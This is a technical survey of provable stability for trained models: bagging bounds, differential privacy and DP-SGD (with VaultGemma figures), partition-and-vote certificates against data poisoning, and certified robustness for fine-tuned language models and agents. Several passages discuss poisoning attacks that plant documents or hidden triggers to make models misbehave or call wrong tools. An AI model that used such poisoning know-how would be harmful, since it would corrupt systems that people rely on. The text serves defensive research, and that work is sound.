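A developer can make almost any training procedure provably stable, mainly by averaging many models, adding noise to the training steps, or splitting the data so that each example reaches only one model. These methods work for neural networks, unlike the penalty on large weights, whose stability proof needs a convex loss. They reduce accuracy, require more computing power, or both, and they differ in which changes to the data they protect against.

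### Averaging over random subsets

Breiman proposed bagging in 1996 as a way to stabilise unstable methods. In one common version, the developer:

1. draws a random subset, or bag, that contains a share p of the n training examples;
2. trains a model on the bag with a fresh seed;
3. repeats this to get B models;
4. averages their predictions for each new input.

Soloff, Barber and Willett (2023), in *Bagging Provides Assumption-free Stability*, proved that this stabilises any algorithm whose predictions lie between 0 and 1. With an unlimited number of bags, the averaged predictor is (ε, δ)-stable if

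δε² ≥ p / (4(n − 1)(1 − p)).

Here δ is the share of training examples whose deletion would change the prediction by more than ε. The guarantee holds for every data set and every input, so it is stronger than the version of (ε, δ)-stability that averages over a data distribution.

With 10,000 examples and bags of half the data, the right-hand side is 0.000025, so at most 100 examples (1%) can each move a given prediction by more than 0.05 when deleted. Suppose the average score for "runway clear" is 0.62 and the system answers "clear" above 0.5. Deleting an example reverses the answer only if it lowers the score by at least 0.12, and at most 17 examples can do that. If the score is 0.501, the guarantee doesn't limit how many examples could reverse the answer.

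The proof is short if each example enters a bag independently with probability p. For a fixed input, let Y be the prediction of a model trained on a random bag.

1. Deleting example i leaves only the bags without it. This changes the average prediction by Cov(Y, Iᵢ)/(1 − p), where Iᵢ is 1 if the bag contains example i and 0 otherwise.
2. One quantity can't be strongly correlated with many independent coin tosses. The squared covariances add up to at most p(1 − p) times the variance of Y.
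3. Because Y lies between 0 and 1, its variance is at most 1/4.
4. The squared changes therefore add up to at most p/(4(1 − p)). Dividing by n gives their average, and Markov's inequality turns that into a limit on how many can be large.

Step 3 fails if predictions have no limits. For example, if an algorithm predicts 1,000 times the number of examples in its bag and p is 1/2, every deletion shifts the average prediction by 500. If predictions have a known range, ε scales with that range, so a change of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 500 metres for distances between 0 and 10,000 metres. Soloff and colleagues suggest clipping each prediction to the range of answers in the training data. This adds only 2/n to δ, because deleting an example changes that range only if its answer is the smallest or the largest.

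The larger practical problem is the number of models. For the example above, Soloff and colleagues' bound requires about 4,800 models to guarantee that at most 2% of deletions change the prediction by more than 0.10. With 100 models, that threshold rises to about 0.40. Training thousands of models is practical for small decision trees but usually not for large neural networks. A better proof would not help much, because for some algorithms the bound for unlimited bags is already within a factor of about three of the best possible.

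The guarantee also covers only the averaged predictor. The separate models remain as unstable as before, so the guarantee doesn't apply if a developer deploys one of them. Nor does it apply to a single compact model trained to imitate the average, unless that training step is stable too.

Bagging also protects poorly against the removal of the single most influential example. Let p be the probability that a bag contains a given example. If an algorithm answers 1 for any input it saw in training and 0 for all others, deleting an input that occurs once in the data moves the bagged average from p to 0. With half-size bags, that is a change of 0.5. Soloff and colleagues proved that no bagging scheme can guarantee a worst-case change smaller than p for every algorithm. Reducing the guaranteed limit to 0.01 therefore requires bags that each hold only 1% of the data.

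### Matching the average to the change

Bagging protects against the deletion of a training example, and *Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* extends the result to removing several examples at once. In September 2026, Barber and Samworth published a general theory that covers other changes to the data. The developer averages the algorithm's output over randomly altered copies of the data, with alterations noisy enough to mask the change in question. If the algorithm's output is bounded, the resulting stability bound depends on the change and the alterations but not on the algorithm.

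For corrupted values, the developer can add random noise to every number in the data set. If the n numbers lie between −b and b, a random s of them are corrupt, and the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, the mean squared change in the output is at most

s(e^(4b²s/σ²) − 1) / (4n).

When the data are 10,000 numbers between −1 and 1 and the noise has σ = 2, the root-mean-square change is at most 0.007 if one number is corrupt and 0.14 if five are. If ten are corrupt, the bound is too large to rule anything out. Raising σ to 6.3 lowers the bound for ten to 0.02, but the noise is then typically several times as large as the data, and a model trained on such noisy copies may learn very little.

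Handling missing data requires a different kind of average, taken over copies of the data with more values removed. If the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the data, the mean squared change is at most 1/λ when the copies have about λ times the usual amount missing. For example, if 1% of values are normally missing, keeping the mean squared change to at most 0.05 requires copies with nearly 20% missing.

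Barber and Samworth analyse an unlimited average and leave open how much accuracy such averaging loses.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy was designed to stop a model from revealing whether a particular record was in its training data, but it also implies stability. An algorithm A is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for all neighbouring data sets S and S′ and every set M of possible models,

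P(A(S) ∈ M) ≤ e^ε P(A(S′) ∈ M) + δ,

where the probabilities are over random seeds. Despite the shared letters, these parameters are not the ones in (ε, δ)-stability.

Take a loss between 0 and 1, and let a and b be the expected losses at one test point after training on S and on S′. The expected loss is the integral, over t from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds t. The definition therefore gives

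a ≤ e^ε b + δ.

The same argument for 1 minus the loss, with S and S′ exchanged, gives 1 − b ≤ e^ε(1 − a) + δ. Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

a − b ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

This is uniform stability, averaged over seeds. If δ is negligible, the limit is 0.05 for ε = 0.1, 0.46 for ε = 1 and 0.76 for ε = 2. The inequality a ≤ e^ε b + δ is more informative about rare failures. If a model trained without some example fails on an input for 0.1% of seeds (b), adding the example can raise the failure rate (a) to at most 0.74% at ε = 2.

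The protection weakens quickly when several examples change, because changing k examples multiplies ε by k. At ε = 2, a failure can become up to 22,000 times as likely after five changes, so the guarantee does not rule out an attack that plants 250 documents.

Differential privacy makes the distributions of models similar, but two runs may still disagree because of training noise. An applicant who retrains a private algorithm once on corrected data could see many predictions change for reasons unrelated to the correction. Privacy is also stricter than necessary for some purposes. Barber and Samworth compare their direct bound for bagging with one derived from a related form of privacy. For half-size bags of 10,000 examples, the direct bound on the mean squared change is 0.000025 and the privacy bound is 0.25.

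### Clipping gradients and adding noise

The standard way to train a private neural network is DP-SGD, a modified form of SGD. At each update, the software:

1. computes a separate gradient for every example in the batch;
2. shortens any gradient longer than a limit C to length C;
3. adds up the gradients, adds normal noise with standard deviation σC to each entry, and divides by the batch size;
4. updates the weights with the result.

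In DP-SGD, clipping limits how much one example can change an update, and noise masks that change at every step. Without the noise, later updates on shared examples can amplify a small difference between two runs. Anything computed from the masked weights alone is also private, and the privacy losses of the separate steps add up to a total for the run. This proof doesn't require the loss function to be convex.

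*PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that computing a separate gradient for each example takes much more memory and time than ordinary training, which needs only the batch's average gradient. The noise is also a bigger problem in larger networks. *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization* (Wang, Bu and Zhang, 2026) shows that when noise dominates an update, its strength relative to the clipped gradient grows with the square root of a layer's width, so making layers four times as wide halves the ratio of gradient to noise.

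The largest batches help most, because they dilute the noise. Google used them for VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters and, at its release in September 2025, the largest open model trained from scratch with differential privacy. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), gives ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Training took 100,000 updates on 2,048 chips, with about 518,000 text sequences per update. The model processed about 53 trillion tokens, counting repeats, which is 200 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter model in the poisoning experiment. At this batch size, the length of the noise in an update is about 4% of the clipping limit. With 500 sequences per update and the same σ, it would be 39 times the clipping limit.

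The guarantee protects one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not one document or author. A long document fills several sequences, and the training mixture repeats some documents up to seven times. The calculation also compares the real data with data in which one sequence is blank. Replacing one sequence with another counts as two such changes, which doubles ε to 4 and raises the limit on the change in expected loss from 0.76 to 0.96.

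This is a very weak guarantee of stability, but the model may be much more stable than the guarantee implies. Google prompted the model with the openings of about a million training passages and detected no memorised continuations, whereas all the earlier non-private Gemma models reproduced some.

### What privacy costs in capability

| Test (% correct) | VaultGemma, 1 billion | Gemma 3, 1 billion | GPT-2, 1.5 billion |
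|---|---|---|---|
| School science (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and McKenna (2025), in a blog post also titled *VaultGemma*, report that the model performs about as well as non-private models from about five years earlier. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2's data and design rather than from private training. Sinha and McKenna also explain that the model essentially does not know a fact that appears in only one training sequence, but can learn facts that appear in many.

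A private model may invent an answer instead of leaving the fact out. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles that it had not seen before. They then had it write articles about AI systems and checked the claims against Wikipedia:

| Fine-tuning | Correct claims about AI topics | Correct claims about science topics |
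|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 52.1% |
| Without privacy | 37.7% | 56.1% |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8% | 53.6% |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6% | 53.5% |

At ε = 8, fine-tuning produced no measurable gain on the AI topics. The private models often had lower perplexity than the non-private one, so a developer who monitored only perplexity would have missed the problem. Ramesh and colleagues also found that VaultGemma was less accurate than the ordinary Gemma models, and that private pre-training reduced accuracy more than private fine-tuning did.

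According to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), Google has also used private fine-tuning on larger models, with several billion parameters spread over thousands of machines. But the guarantee then covers only the fine-tuning data.

### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Some defences against data poisoning guarantee that a particular answer would stay the same however a limited number of training examples were changed, whether by an attacker or by mistake. In *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020), a fixed formula assigns each example to one of k partitions based on its content. The developer trains a separate model on each partition, and the models vote on each new input. Adding or removing an example alters one partition, so it changes at most one vote. This requires training to be repeatable, so that a model whose partition stays the same also casts the same vote.

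Suppose 100 models, each trained on a separate partition of the data, vote on whether a runway is usable, with 70 votes for yes and 30 for no. Adding or deleting one training image can change at most one vote. If 19 votes change, the result is still 51 to 49, so 19 additions or deletions can't reverse the answer, but 20 could produce a tie. Replacing an image counts as a deletion and an addition, because the new image may belong to a different partition, so nine replacements can't reverse the answer either. Even a unanimous vote could be reversed by altering 50 partitions if ties go the other way.

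*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee covers hidden triggers if the attacker needs to alter training data to plant them. The developer counts the votes on the input that contains the trigger.

Dividing the training data among 100 models and having them vote is an extreme form of bagging, in which each example influences only one model. The drawback is that each model learns from only 1% of the data. If 50 of 50,000 photographs show grass strips, only about 40 of the models will be trained on any of them, and the other 60 or so will have to recognise grass strips from what they learned about other kinds of runway.

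The loss of accuracy can be severe for graph data, such as papers linked by citations. In *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), splitting the labels of one citation network into 100 partitions cut ordinary accuracy to just over 20%. A modified method restored it to 70–80% in most cases. When both labels and links could be corrupt, the data supported only about ten partitions, and hardly any predictions could be certified against even one change.

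Results improve with more data per partition. Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the test images of handwritten digits against more than 500 additions or deletions. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that no method can do fundamentally better than partitioning. If the most efficient learner needs 500 clean examples to get an input right, then a training set of 50,000 can tolerate only on the order of 100 bad examples (50,000/500). Partitioning comes within a constant factor of this limit, but the limit is unproven.

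Constant factors still matter in practice. The usual certificate assumes that one wrong label is enough to change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues instead calculate how many wrong labels each model can tolerate (*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, 2026). In the runway example, 20 models must switch to tie the vote. If each needs at least five wrong labels to switch, a tie takes at least 100 wrong labels instead of 20. On CIFAR-10, ten partitions analysed this way tolerated up to 26.5% more wrong labels, at the median, than 1,000 partitions under the usual assumption. But the exact calculation covers only labelling errors and applies to idealised, infinitely wide networks.

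### Certificates for fine-tuned models

A developer who starts with a model trained elsewhere needs fewer examples, which makes it easier to use partitions or other defences. *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) adapts such a model to new image classes from a handful of examples. On one standard data set, 96% of the adapted model's test answers were correct and certified to stay correct with three corrupt examples.

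Text is harder to certify than a single label, because changing one word changes the context for every later word. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, therefore distinguish two guarantees. A passage is stable if no permitted change to the training data could alter any of its tokens, and valid if no permitted change could produce a specified harmful output. Validity is often easier to achieve and closer to what a safety engineer needs, since many different wordings of an answer are harmless.

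A defence using partitions and votes certified that changing up to 0.5% of the fine-tuning data could not make an agent call particular wrong tools. In models trained on human preferences, it could certify the stability of passages of about eight tokens. When the models were attacked in practice, the defence reduced the attacks' success rate from 40–48% to below 6%.

Training on disjoint partitions adds little computation, because each example still goes to only one model. Answering takes much more computation, because every model has to run for every token. Ghitu and Wicker reduced the resulting delay by fine-tuning only part of each model, but this weakened the guarantees. An aircraft computer with strict limits on time and memory might not be able to run 100 networks.

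### Bounding every model that training could produce

Abstract Gradient Training tracks upper and lower limits on every weight during training. It doesn't use voting, so the developer deploys one ordinary model. However, according to Mohgaonkar and colleagues, within a few training steps the limits become too loose to guarantee anything, especially with more than two classes.

In October 2026, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* used these limits to calculate generalisation bounds for the data set a developer has. Extending a certificate from one data set to the whole distribution makes it much weaker. Suppose the developer has 500 examples, and the certificates show that replacing k of them changes the average loss on new data by at most 0.01k. The method gives less weight to larger k but must consider every k, and the largest weighted value is about 0.086. The final correction,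 at 95% confidence, raises this to 0.33, compared with the limit of 0.01 for one replacement on the actual data. With 50,000 examples and a limit of 0.0001 per replacement, the bound falls to about 0.03.

Even that bound covers only the average gap over training sets, and a version for the developer's own model is much looser. With 500 examples, it takes the largest change in loss that replacing the whole training set could cause and multiplies it by about 56.

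The experiments with images and text were small. Most used 500 training examples and a classifier with one hidden layer of 16 units:

| Task | What the classifier received |
|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 50 numbers summarising each image |
| Animals or vehicles, from ten ImageNet classes | Features from a frozen ResNet-18 |
| Hateful or harmless posts | Features from frozen language models with about 1 to 2 billion parameters |

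Computing the bounds for 100 values of k took two to four seconds on average. The bounds were orders of magnitude tighter than other bounds with a valid proof. Estimated versions of Kuzborskij and Lampert's data-dependent bound were sometimes tighter, but they fell below the true generalisation gap, so they were not valid bounds.

### Choosing a method

| Method | Guarantee | Change to the data | Main cost | Demonstrated scale |
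|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bagging | Few deletions can move the average prediction much | Deleting an example | Thousands of models for a useful limit | Simulations with 500 examples |
| Averaging over noisy or incomplete copies | Small mean squared change | Random corruption or missing values | Unknown loss of accuracy; many models | Theory only |
| DP-SGD | Similar distributions of models, for every data set | Any change to one example; weak for several | 20 to 29 percentage points on three of VaultGemma's tests; very large batches | 1 billion parameters from scratch; several billion in fine-tuning |
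| Partition and vote | The same answer to a given input | Any change to a limited number of examples | Less data per model; every model runs for each answer | Fine-tuned language models |
| Limits on all reachable weights | The same answer, or a limited change in loss, for the actual data set | Any change to a limited number of examples | A few extra training runs; limits may be too wide | 16-unit classifiers on frozen features |

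For a runway detector, partitioning is probably the most practical of these if the developer freezes a large feature extractor and trains 100 small classifiers on its output. The extractor runs once per image, so the votes add little computation. The certificate then covers errors in the runway labels, but not in the data used to train the extractor, where a fault could change all 100 votes.
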